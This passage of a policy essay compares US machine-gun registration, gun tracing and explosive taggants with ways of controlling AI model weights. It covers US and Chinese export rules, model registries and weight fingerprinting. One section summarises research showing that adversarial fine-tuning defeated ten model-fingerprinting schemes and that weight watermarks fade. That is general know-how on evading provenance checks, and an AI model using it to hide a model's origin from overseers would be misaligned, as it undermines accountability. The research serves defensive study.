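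Since then the civilian supply has only been able to shrink, as guns wear out or owners give them up. In 2016, in answer to a records request, ATF counted 175,977 machine guns that civilians could still buy and sell. The registry held about 490,000 machine guns, but most of the rest were newer guns that only government agencies and certain licensed businesses can have. Imports can't add to the civilian supply either, since federal law allows them only for government use, for research, or as test models or dealers' samples.

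Prices rose, as an economist would expect. A registered M16 rifle that cost roughly $1,000 in the mid-1980s now usually sells for more than $30,000, about ten times as much after adjusting for inflation. The cheapest submachine guns have gone from a few hundred dollars to around $10,000. The $200 tax adds less than 1% to the price of a $30,000 rifle.

Much of that price is for the registration. Conversion devices that manufacturers registered in 1986 also sell for tens of thousands of dollars, although their metal is worth very little. An unregistered part that does the same job costs a tiny fraction as much, and possessing one is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

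### Why registered machine guns rarely appear in crimes

Writers on gun policy usually count two killings with lawfully registered machine guns since 1934, both in Ohio. A Dayton police officer shot an informant in 1988, and a killing in 1992 may have involved a registered gun. No agency keeps a tally, and national homicide statistics do not show whether a gun was registered, so the count may miss some cases. It also leaves out accidents. Still, the true number is probably very small.

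One possible reason is that there are so few of these machine guns, about 176,000. Americans own something like 400 million guns and commit about 15,000 gun homicides a year, or one for every 27,000 guns. At that rate, the machine guns would account for six or seven killings a year and about 260 since 1986. Most killers use handguns, and many machine guns are too big to hide, but even a tenth of the average rate would give 26 killings since 1986, so the small number of guns is only part of the explanation. This matters for AI because nobody can limit the number of copies of a published file.

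High prices don't explain why registered machine guns were rarely used in crime, because such crime was already rare when the guns were affordable. In 1984, ATF director Stephen Higgins told Congress that registered machine guns were so rarely involved in crime that they were not a law enforcement problem. The freeze was still two years away, and a buyer could get a registered machine gun for a few hundred dollars plus a tax that had lost most of its value to inflation. A government that credited high prices might want to make powerful AI models expensive, which would shut out students and small hospitals but not well-funded criminal groups.

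Explaining the low number by the owners' wealth has the same timing problem. Someone who can spend $30,000 on a collector's item probably has a career and a house to lose and won't risk the gun in a robbery, but the buyers of 1984 didn't need to be rich. If wealth did explain the low number, it would support limiting the best models to large, established companies. That fits how AI companies choose customers for their least restricted models, though a rich organization with bad intentions would still qualify.

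Vetting fits the timing better, since the application, fingerprints and registration were all required before the freeze. The low crime rate could reflect ATF's refusals, or people with criminal plans may not apply. Owners also know that a gun left at a crime scene could be traced to them. Silencers offer a rough test, because they went through the same approval without a freeze and many cost only several hundred dollars. In 2017 Ronald Turk, then one of ATF's most senior officials, wrote that the agency recommended about 44 people a year for prosecution over silencers, when about 1.3 million were registered. This is only modest support for vetting, because a silencer is less useful to most criminals than a machine gun.

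If vetting is the main reason, the lesson for AI applies mostly to hosted access and hardly at all to open weights, which people can download without asking anyone for approval.

The approval system has kept registered machine guns out of crime but has done much less about substitutes. Criminals who want an automatic weapon can use an illegal conversion device, so there is still machine-gun fire on the streets. For AI, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model.

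### The American rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which the newsletter AI Central describes as a three-tier licensing framework for exports of advanced computing. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it was also the first US rule to control model weights specifically. A company would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, although some companies based in the United States or 18 close allies would have been exempt.

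The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one so, unlike the $200 tax, the threshold for control would have adjusted automatically, rising as open models improved.

The exemption makes sense for files that are already public. American export controls have long excluded published information, and a license can't stop a foreign buyer from getting something that anyone can download. But the exemption also covered the decision to publish, which can't be undone and is harder for the government to follow up than a transfer to a single recipient. A developer would have needed a license to send its weights to one hospital in Brazil, but not to post the same weights for the whole world.

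Few companies would have published a model just to avoid the paperwork, because they would have given away a product that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to make. The exemption mattered more for companies that already wanted to publish. BIS judged at the time that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, and on that view it made sense not to require a license. A government that came to see open models as dangerous would need to require a license to publish them.

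The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and called it too complex and bureaucratic. The United States has had no general rule on exporting weights since, though in June 2026 it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models through an order to the company.

### China's Announcement No. 48

In *Announcement No. 48* (商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号), dated October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the national list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large models, computing clusters and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The public had until November 15 to comment.

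Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球), lists the draft's tests for large models. A model's core technology would be restricted, and so need a license, if it meets any one of them:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

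Other tests depend on training data. Regardless of the model's size, companies could not export one trained on what China classifies as "core" national data, and would need a license to export one trained on "important" data, according to *What Is China's "AI Ban"?* (中国AI禁令”是怎么回事, 2026), an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

Some entries on the list are clearly meant to prevent harm. One would ban exporting technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and another would restrict exporting technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The tests for large models look more like a way to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. A parameter count is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and a top-ten ranking mostly reflects how much a competitor would want it.

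An advantage of the ranking test over a fixed number is that a model drops out of the top ten when better ones appear. But this means a Chinese developer's duties could end simply because an American company released a new model. Two reasonable rankings could also disagree about which model is tenth.

The license requirements are still a draft, but exporters have had to register since October 16, and this requirement will last until the revised list takes effect. An exporter has to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The commerce ministry can also order registration in other cases. The exporter reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The requirement also covers exports already under way on October 16.

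The point about foreign control was probably prompted by the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced that December that it was buying the company. In April 2026, China ordered the parties to undo the deal, and Manus said in August that the deal was over. A technology can come under foreign control without anyone sending a file across a border, because a foreign buyer can acquire the company that holds it.

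Exporters judge for themselves whether they need to register, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, which Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries* (两部门, 2026) reproduces. Registering seems to be easy, which makes this self-assessment less risky. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax, had completed the process by October 22, less than a week after it began. They could then release models openly and license them for use overseas. The news came from Yuyuan Tantian, which wanted to reassure the industry. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes it as saying that companies can continue business "as usual".

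### What counts as sending a model abroad

China's draft treats the same model very differently depending on whether foreigners run it themselves or send it requests through an API, an interface that connects their software to the provider's servers. The American rule made some of the same distinctions.

| How foreigners get the model | Do the weights leave the country? | China's draft, for a restricted model | US rule of January 2025, for a closed model above 10^26 FLOP |
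|---|---|---|---|
| Website, app or API | No | No license | No license |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Yes | Automatic license | License, with exceptions |
| Customer's servers abroad | Yes | License | License, with exceptions |
| Public download | Yes | Automatic license if new, none if already public | No license |

With an automatic license, the government approves the export almost as soon as the company reports it. This is sensible for the developer's own servers abroad, because the developer still controls the file. It is harder to defend on safety grounds for a public download, because a company would get immediate approval to give a model to everyone but would have to wait for the government to review a plan to install it at one foreign bank. The ministry says it wants to encourage open development, and open models have won Chinese companies many users abroad.

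So both governments chose to be most lenient about open release, the kind of transfer that is hardest to reverse. Because China would still require a license for a new open release, even if it granted the license automatically, the ministry would learn of the release beforehand and could later switch to deciding case by case. The American exemption would have given BIS no such notice.

The draft also exempts small versions of a model that run on a customer's own device, such as a phone, even though their weights do cross the border. The ministry presumably thinks models this small aren't worth controlling.

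### A sale in which the seller keeps the goods

When ATF approves the sale of a machine gun, it can assume that the seller will no longer have the gun and that the total number of machine guns will stay the same. If the new owner secretly sells it, an investigator who asks to see the gun may discover that it is gone.

A developer that sells its model weights still has them, and the buyer can copy them for someone else and still show an inspector the copy it bought. If everyone with a copy made one for a new person each week, a single copy would become 1,024 in ten weeks. By approving the first sale, the government decides who gets the second copy, but it depends on the buyer's honesty for all the later ones.

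In the terms of the National Firearms Act, sending a file is closer to making a gun than to selling one. The act also requires anyone who wants to make a registered weapon to apply first, pay any tax due and wait for approval. An AI law could not require approval for literally every new copy, because a company that runs a popular model copies it onto thousands of chips and into backups. The law would have to ignore copies within a company and cover only those that let someone new run and copy the model without the developer's help. That is probably the most workable meaning of "transfer" for model weights.

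Such a rule could work while very few organizations have the weights. The developer may share them with one or two cloud companies and perhaps a government laboratory. These organizations are easy to identify, rarely exchange weights, and have commercial or security reasons to keep them secret. A regulator could require each recipient to meet security standards before receiving the weights and to get approval before passing them on. But closed weights are scarce only because their owners choose to restrict them. Meta approved the researchers who received LLaMA in 2023, and after a single leak, others could get the weights without approval.

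### When only the answers cross a border

Hosted access is a little like firing a machine gun at a commercial shooting range. Customers don't have to apply to ATF, because the range keeps the gun and its staff watch them use it.

China's draft follows this logic. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through APIs. The exclusion covers models on the restricted list, but the ministry's answers do not address hosted access to technology on the prohibited list.

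The United States took the opposite view in its June 2026 order, when BIS treated giving someone access to a model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls this novel. It adds that, if the models themselves were the controlled item, this would be the first time the Commerce Department had controlled an AI model rather than its weights or source code.

The two positions suit different purposes. A government that mainly wants to keep its technology at home should worry about the weights. If it wants to stop foreign hackers from using the model, it has to worry about access as well, since a hacker can get the model to write an attack program without having the weights. The comparison with a shooting range fails here because a customer of an AI model can keep whatever the model wrote, while a customer of a range leaves the gun behind.

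Customers can also train their own model on large numbers of a hosted model's answers, giving it some of the original's abilities. China's exclusion of hosted access therefore lets a little of the technology out, though much less than a copy of the weights would.

Approval before each transfer would not work well for hosted access, because a customer may send thousands of requests a day and no agency could approve them one by one. A government could approve the customer's account instead.

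### Whether a freeze could make files scarce

The price of a registered machine gun rose because nobody could lawfully add to the supply. A freeze on model weights would have trouble limiting supply because weights are cheap to copy. By contrast, training a model with 2 trillion parameters using 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

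A version compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up one terabyte. An internet connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in a little over two hours, and storing it costs perhaps $100. The second copy therefore costs less than a millionth as much as the first. Anyone who has the file can supply everyone else at that cost, so the price of a copy can't stay high for long unless all the holders refuse to share. A published model may have thousands of holders whom nobody can identify.

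If a government froze the number of lawful copies anyway, permissions would become scarce, but files would be as plentiful as before. A bank or a hospital might pay a great deal for a registered copy because it can't risk breaking the law, while a criminal would use an unregistered copy for free. The market for registered and illegal conversion devices already looks like this. The price gap would be wider for files, because an illegal copy is identical to the lawful one and nobody has to manufacture or smuggle it.

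The hardware to run the model stays scarce. One terabyte of weights requires at least eight of the high-memory chips found in data centers, which rent for about $16 an hour in total. This requirement is a real obstacle for someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once, but it hardly hinders someone who needs a few answers.

A freeze on new releases is more plausible. It would stop the best open model from getting better, though it would not reduce the number of copies of any existing model. This could help a lot if the next generation would be much more dangerous than the current one. It would also raise the value of existing copies less than the 1986 freeze did for machine guns. A registered M16 holds its value partly because civilians can't lawfully buy a newer machine gun, while honest users of a frozen open model could switch to better hosted ones.

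Developers would have a strong incentive to publish whatever they had before the deadline, much as gun manufacturers rushed to beat theirs in the spring of 1986. People could also keep improving the models they had already downloaded by fine-tuning them or connecting them to better software. Since the strongest open-weight models come from China, whose draft would approve new releases automatically, an American freeze would mainly stop American releases.

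## Registries, serial numbers and tracing

ATF can approve the sale of a machine gun because it already has a record of the gun and its owner. Congress has forbidden a central record of ordinary guns, so to trace a pistol found at a murder scene, ATF has to ask the manufacturer where it went, then ask each business in turn until it reaches the shop that sold it. Canada used to register every gun but stopped registering most rifles and shotguns in 2012. New Zealand is now building a registry of all guns.

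### The machine-gun registry and its errors

An entry in the National Firearms Act registry lists the weapon's make, model and serial number, the owner's name and address, and the history of transfers. Gun owners complained to Congress that mistakes in these entries could send innocent people to prison. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated and published its findings in *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration* (2007).

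In November 2006 the registry listed about 1.9 million weapons. Of these, 391,532 were machine guns and nearly half were flash-bang grenades, which can be used only once. Of 299 ATF inspectors surveyed, 46.5% said the registry did not match a dealer's actual stock "always" or "most of the time". About 44% said the registry was wrong that often, while 2% said the dealers were. The database sometimes created two records for one weapon or listed the wrong owner. Editing one weapon's record could change the records of every other weapon on the same form.

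A single bad entry is enough to produce a discrepancy for a dealer with hundreds of guns, so these answers don't mean that half the entries were wrong. But in 1995 the head of the ATF branch that ran the registry told colleagues in a training session that its error rate had been 49 to 50% a year earlier and had since fallen below 8%.

The investigators found no case in which an error had led to a wrongful charge or seizure, but ATF seldom tested the registry this way. From 2000 to 2006, prosecutors charged only 15 dealers with violating the National Firearms Act and nothing else. Owners can also prove registration with their approved application. But a machine-gun owner is in serious trouble if both that paper and ATF's entry are lost, because nobody can add a civilian machine gun to the registry any more.

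The number of registered silencers has grown from 150,364 in 2006 to well over 5 million, according to *More than a Quarter Million Suppressor eForms Have Been Processed*, an article in the National Rifle Association (NRA) magazine America's 1st Freedom. In January 2026, when the tax on silencers fell to zero, ATF processed more than 260,000 electronic forms in about three weeks, compared with a normal volume of about 2,500 a day.

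### Registration as a confession

The National Firearms Act's original registry conflicted with the privilege against self-incrimination, and any new registry of dangerous things could have the same problem. The act did not require people to register weapons they had made or acquired in compliance with its other rules, so the people who had to register were mostly those with illegal weapons. The defendant in *Haynes v. United States* (1968) won in the U.S. Supreme Court for this reason.

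Congress rebuilt the system within months. It made manufacturers, importers and sellers responsible for registering weapons, and it barred prosecutors from using the information in a registration against the person who filed it for crimes committed earlier or at the same time. It also gave people with unregistered weapons a 30-day amnesty, ending on December 1, 1968. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new version in *Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades.

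A law that banned an AI model and required everyone with a copy to register it would run into the same problem. The privilege against self-incrimination protects people but not corporations, so Congress could still require developers and cloud companies to report what they have. It could offer individuals another amnesty, but few would have much reason to accept, since a file is far easier to hide than a machine gun.

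### Every gun in Canada and New Zealand

In 1995 Canada's Parliament passed a law that required gun owners to get a license and register ordinary rifles and shotguns. Canadians had already been registering handguns since 1934. The government expected the program to cost taxpayers C$2 million after fees. By 2002 the estimate had reached C$1 billion, according to a Toronto Star story summarized in NRA-ILA's *1 billion cost of gun registry draws* (2002). The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002) found that the Justice Department had not given Parliament enough information to scrutinize the program. The auditors stopped examining the program's finances because the data were too unreliable.

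Canada's firearms program had a net cost of C$946 million from 1995 to March 2005. That figure includes licensing owners, so the registry alone cost less. In 2010 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which by then ran the program, estimated that no longer registering rifles and shotguns would save only about C$1 million to C$4 million a year. Most of the money had gone into setting the system up. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) found that a replacement computer system was far over budget, partly because work began before the government had written the rules the system was supposed to apply.

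The same audit found that officials had never assessed the quality of the registry's data and did not know how many records were incomplete. Officials relied on volunteers to verify guns, and Auditor General Sheila Fraser told a parliamentary committee that these volunteers could verify their own guns (transcript on openparliament.ca).

The registry helped in some cases. After a gunman murdered four RCMP officers at Mayerthorpe, Alberta, in 2005, a registered rifle at the scene led police to two men who had helped him. Police queried the system thousands of times a day, but many queries were sent automatically whenever an officer looked up a name or address. Studies disagree on whether the law reduced killings. Caillin Langmann, a Canadian physician, examined homicides from 1974 to 2008 and found no benefit from the law. Étienne Blais and colleagues, using data through 2004, credited it with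 a modest fall in gun homicides. Neither study separates the registry's effect from that of licensing, which began under the same law.

Canada's Parliament abolished the registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012 and ordered the records destroyed. Quebec sued to keep its share of the records and lost in the Supreme Court of Canada by 5 votes to 4, then built its own registry.

New Zealand abandoned a registry of rifles in 1983 because its records were so out of date. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Parliament ordered a new registry. It opened in June 2023, and existing license holders have five years from then to enter their guns. One of its purposes is to catch licensed people who buy guns for gangs, a form of straw purchasing. If a buyer has twenty registered pistols but can produce only two, police can ask where the others went. A background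 check at the time of sale can't uncover the missing guns, and the registry helps only if police inspect what buyers have. It is still too new for anyone to know whether it reduces crime.

### The American ban on a central registry

The 1986 law that closed the machine-gun registry also barred the federal government from setting up "any system of registration" for other guns, their owners or their sales. Since then Congress has prohibited ATF from spending money to centralize dealers' records. But dealers who go out of business must still send their records to ATF within 30 days, and these have piled up. By 2013 there were so many boxes that the government's building manager warned that the floor would collapse, so ATF put the overflow in shipping containers in the parking lot (NPR, 2013).

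ATF now scans the records. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) says the agency had about 1.3 billion images in June 2025 and was receiving about 6.8 million records a month. Staff can't search the images by name. In 2024 Steven Dettelbach, then ATF's director, said the agency paid to have the search function removed from its copy of Adobe Acrobat.

Gun-rights groups nevertheless call the collection an illegal registry. Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026) presents the case of one such group, Gun Owners of America. Michael Cloud, a Republican congressman, challenged ATF over the collection, which had grown to 1.4 billion records (Vespa, *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun*, 2026). The House Oversight Committee took up the matter in November (Knighton, *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning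 Facts*, 2026).

The critics have a point about how weak the barrier to a searchable registry is. Paper records in shipping containers protected owners' privacy mostly because they were inconvenient to search. If text recognition costs a tenth of a cent per page, ATF could make all 1.3 billion images searchable for about $1.3 million. Schlangen (2026) argues in *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete* that an AI system could infer who owns which guns by combining sales records, background checks and trace data, without anyone building a registry. Schlangen doesn't claim that the government is doing this. But keeping these databases separate is itself a safeguard, and federal policy now favors feeding government data into AI models.

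### How a trace works

A trace begins when police recover a gun and send ATF a description, including the serial number. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes the remaining steps. Staff first check the description, because about 30% of guns are misidentified. Then they look for a match in earlier traces, theft reports and reports of multiple sales, which can identify the buyer at once. If there is no match, they contact the manufacturer or importer, who looks up which wholesaler received the gun. The wholesaler names the shop, and the shop finds the form the buyer signed. Each business has 24 hours to reply. If the shop has closed, ATF staff search images of its old records. They needed such records for 53% of trace requests from 2000 to 2021.

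In 2013 ATF could finish about 90% of urgent traces within a day, while routine traces took about a week. An urgent trace can be fast enough to help police catch a killer. After the 2022 shooting at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, a trace of the gun left behind identified its buyer, and police arrested him within hours.

ATF reported completing 84% of traces in 2021, but completing a trace only required confirming who made or imported the gun. A better measure is how often ATF found a buyer, which it did in 464,325 of 614,995 traces (76%) in fiscal 2024. This fits ATF's (2026) statement that "roughly 75%" of requests produce a useful lead. The buyer often isn't the person who fired the gun, because it may have changed hands several times after the dealer sold it, and the dealer's records don't cover those later transfers.

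ATF's 2026 proposal would let dealers discard old forms. The agency would also destroy closed dealers' records after 20 or 30 years, partly to calm fears of a registry. ATF argued that records matter less as they age.

| Fiscal year | Traces that found a buyer | Using records over 20 years old | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 210,312 | 56,620 | 27% |
| 2019 | 308,660 | 55,421 | 18% |
| 2024 | 464,325 | 49,920 | 11% |
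| 2025 | 477,401 | 50,972 | 11% |

The share of traces that need old records has fallen mainly because ATF now traces far more guns. The number of these traces has hardly changed, as Parsons (2026) objects in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for the gun-control group Everytown. ATF replies that older guns are more likely to have been resold, so the first buyer is a weaker lead. Both points are right, but the proposal would still give up tens of thousands of leads a year to settle an argument that critics say would remain open.

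In the United States, many large gun manufacturers and wholesalers let ATF look up a serial number in their sales records through a secure website, as described in ATF's *Fact Sheet*. ATF can search only by serial number, and the company keeps the data. After an incident, a government could query cloud companies the same way about a particular chip or account, without collecting a list of all their customers.

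### Guns without numbers

Tracing fails if the gun has no serial number. According to Everytown (2026), police asked ATF to trace 92,702 privately made guns from 2017 to 2023, or 4% of all traced crime guns. Many had been assembled from kits. Guns made before 1968, when federal law began to require serial numbers and dealer records for tracing, fell from 12% of trace requests in 2000 to 3% in 2021.

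Criminals also remove serial numbers, which is a federal crime, and ATF has a laboratory program for identifying these guns. Serial numbers are useful even though they can be removed. Most guns reach police with a readable number because most people don't bother to remove it, and a gun with a filed-off number is incriminating in itself.

### Marking explosives

A bomb destroys any serial number printed on it. In the 1970s 3M developed an alternative called "identification taggants", which are tiny plastic chips with colored layers whose order encodes the explosive's manufacturer and batch. Explosives makers would mix thousands of them into each batch. Some would survive the blast, and investigators could read the code under a microscope and look up who had bought from that batch.

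Taggants helped solve at least one criminal case. In 1979, during a federal test of the technology, a bomb in a pickup truck killed a steelworker in Maryland. Taggants in the debris led police to a sales record naming James McFillin, a relative of the victim, and a jury convicted him.

*Taggants in Explosives* (1980), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that adding tracing chips called taggants to explosives would help police against most bombers, though less against the most sophisticated ones. But in some tests with high concentrations of taggants, one type of gunpowder and one explosive became less stable, and this had to be resolved before manufacturers could safely add the chips. Explosives makers and the NRA opposed the plan, and Congress stopped it the same year.

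Congress ordered another study after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) again advised against requiring identification taggants for the time being, because of doubts about their cost, safety and usefulness. The Oklahoma City bomb was mostly fertilizer, and tagging all the country's fertilizer would have been very different from tagging dynamite.

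Switzerland has required taggants in commercial explosives since 1980, and Swiss police have credited them with helping to solve bombings. Such a requirement is easy to carry out in a small country with few manufacturers, and taggants don't help trace homemade explosives. But the Swiss experience suggests that the safety problems Americans worried about were at least manageable.

Governments found it easier to agree on a simpler marker that only makes plastic explosives detectable. In December 1988 a bomb made with plastic explosive destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Under a 1991 convention signed in Montreal, countries require manufacturers to add a chemical that gives off a vapor dogs and machines can detect. They also agreed to use up or destroy unmarked stocks, with up to 15 years for military supplies. The chemical doesn't show who made or bought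 the explosive, so nobody has to keep track of batches or buyers.

### Registering chips and data centers

Like guns, AI chips are physical objects that can be registered, and each one has a serial number. A registry could list each chip's owner and data center, and inspectors could check a sample of chips against it.

The sample needed to detect missing chips can be small. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips at one site and has secretly sent 1% of them elsewhere. If an inspector checks 300 registry entries at random, the chance that all 300 chips are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

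This works only if the registry is accurate. If 1% of the entries contain clerical errors, the inspector will find about three mismatches at an honest company too, and will struggle to tell a typing mistake from smuggling. ATF's inspectors had this problem with the machine-gun registry. Entries would also go out of date as chips break and move. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. Registration would have to be automatic, with location checks built into the chips or their software, or the registry would soon be as unreliable as Canada's.

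Whole data centers are easier to list. The European Union already requires those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a central database. The database was meant for climate policy and doesn't show what the computers are doing, but it shows that governments can collect data centers' names and locations.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required American companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size has about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly a month at 40% efficiency. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which would take 96 days, was too small to report, so the order also required companies to report the training runs themselves.

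### Reports of training runs

BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports under that order in September 2024 and estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. The rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act does require a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the Act's compute threshold.

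Because so few companies train large models, a registry of large training runs would be cheap compared with any gun registry. A regulator could ask for each run's date, location, amount of computing and safety test results, and check the first three against electricity bills and chip records. The main gap, as with any compute threshold, is that a capable model trained with slightly less computing would not have to be registered.

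In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues are more skeptical about registering models. They point out that a registry is harder to run than it looks, because someone has to check whether its entries are true. Sponsors of clinical trials have to report results in a federal database, and in one sample almost 55% had broken the rules. Officials could have fined them thousands of dollars a day but avoided doing so. An AI regulator might need a thorough audit to confirm what a developer reported.

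They also worry about the number of models. Hugging Face had more than 120,000 when they wrote, and it now has more than 2 million. A registry covering even a small fraction of these could overwhelm its staff, who might then overlook the few dangerous ones. Raising the threshold for registration would shorten the list to a few dozen large models but omit most altered versions, including those with their safeguards removed.

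Guha and colleagues expect evasion as well. Nvidia responded to export controls by designing slower chips that fell below the limit, and a developer could modify a model so that it doesn't meet the criteria for registration. They still see some uses for registration. It gives each model a standard name, so if hospitals and police report accidents involving AI, officials can tell which reports concern the same model. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after being required to register.

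The second benefit is plausible for large AI companies, which have lawyers and reputations, but doubtful for an anonymous person who posts altered weights.

### China's filing system

China already has the most extensive registry of generative AI. Since August 2023, a company must file with the internet regulator and submit a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which covers most chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The tests cover political content first, then matters such as discrimination and privacy.

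The regulator had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025. It publishes their names and filing numbers, which companies must display. The process is called "filing" in Chinese, but in practice it is a license because officials can withhold the number. A business that builds a product on an approved model goes through a simpler registration.

The system is workable because it attaches the number to a public service run by a known company, which officials can contact if the service breaks the rules. It doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or models that someone has downloaded and runs at home. China's new requirement to register technology before exporting it adds a record of what leaves the country, but the exporter supplies that record too.

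### Fingerprints for model weights

A cryptographic hash works somewhat like a serial number for a file. Anyone can compute this short code from the file's full contents, and two people with the same file will get the same code. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, so a hash can identify exact copies of a model but not fine-tuned versions.

To trace altered models, researchers use fingerprints, which are traits that a modified version is likely to keep. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford, describes a method that compares the weights directly. It relies on the fact that the units inside a neural network can be reordered without changing its answers. If two models were trained separately, the orders of their units are unrelated, so shuffling the units should make the models look neither more nor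 less alike. If one model descends from the other, the original order will match much better than nearly any shuffle. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models, including fine-tuned ones. The paper also presents a second test for cases where someone has deliberately rearranged the units.

This requires the weights of both models. A company that runs a stolen or banned model on its own servers won't hand them over, so the investigator has to work from the model's answers.

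Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, also at Stanford, found a way to do this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). A model tends to predict text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model shows the same pattern on the original's training examples, it probably descends from the original. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the odds of so strong a pattern arising by chance were at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The investigator needs the order of the training data and the probabilities that the suspect model gives to text, and many services don't reveal those probabilities. A registry could keep the training order in confidence for this purpose.

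Alternatively, the developer can plant a fingerprint by training the model to give secret answers to secret questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 of these pairs into a model with 8 billion parameters without making it noticeably worse, and found that the fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. With that many pairs, a developer could put a different set in each authorized recipient's copy of the weights and use them to trace a leaked copy to its source. Taggants do something similar for batches of explosives.

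But ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test, since the person doing it isn't trying to hide anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, published later in 2025, Nasery and other colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and defeated all ten while keeping the models useful.

Watermarks in a model's text have a related weakness. A provider can make its hosted model favor certain words in a pattern that software can detect. If the weights are public, the user controls how the model picks its words and can leave the pattern out. Researchers can train the pattern into the weights instead, but Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2025 that watermarks made with existing methods did not last through common changes to the model, such as fine-tuning and merging.

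A fingerprint is useful in about the same way as a serial number. It will catch people who don't know about it or don't bother to remove it, and probably many companies that reuse a model carelessly. It can't be the only defense against a capable thief. It also can't be used to trace a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the new model inherits no weights.

False accusations are also possible. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI said that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the models' weights. Huawei denied it, and its developers said the same method gave high scores for unrelated models. Before revoking a license, a court or regulator would need to know how often a test wrongly matches independent models. Zhu's test provides that error rate under stated assumptions, but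 a correlation alone does not.

### What a registry could record about a file

A regulator who wanted to register AI would be able to fill in very different amounts of the form for different things.

| Entry | Data center chip | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number | Version name and filing number | Hash of the original files, plus any fingerprints |
| Maker | Known | Known | Known for the original, often unknown for altered versions |
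| Who has it | The registered owner | The provider and any authorized partners | Unknown after publication |
| Number of copies | One | Known to the provider | Unknown |
| Changes | Repairs and moves | Updates that the provider reports | Only those that someone declares |
| How to check | Inspect a sample | Examine the provider's systems | Compare a suspect copy with the original |

For an open-weight model, the registry could accurately record that a named company published certain files on a certain date, how much computing power it used, the test results and any accidents reported since. It could also list the sites that offered the files and the number of downloads each counted. Downloads would not equal copies, because one person may download a model ten times and another may download it once and pass it to a thousand people.

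For closed weights, a registry could also list every organization authorized to hold them and require an update whenever the list changes. The list would include every holder only as long as nobody stole the files. It should therefore be labeled "authorized holders", since no developer can prove that there are no others.

The difference matters most if a law makes it a crime to have an unregistered copy. In cases over unregistered machine guns, prosecutors use the registry to show that the government has no record of the gun. A machine gun has one serial number and one registered owner, so a diligent search can establish whether it is registered, if the records are good. A banned file on someone's computer might be an exact copy of one that a university holds lawfully, and nothing in the file would show whether the university had supplied it. The government would have to prove where the person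 got it, or require every lawful holder to have a permit in their own name.

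## Storage, theft and recall

A person can avoid every check on buyers by stealing from someone who has passed them. Federal law sets detailed rules for storing explosives and makes owners report thefts within a day. It requires less of gun dealers and almost nothing of private gun owners.

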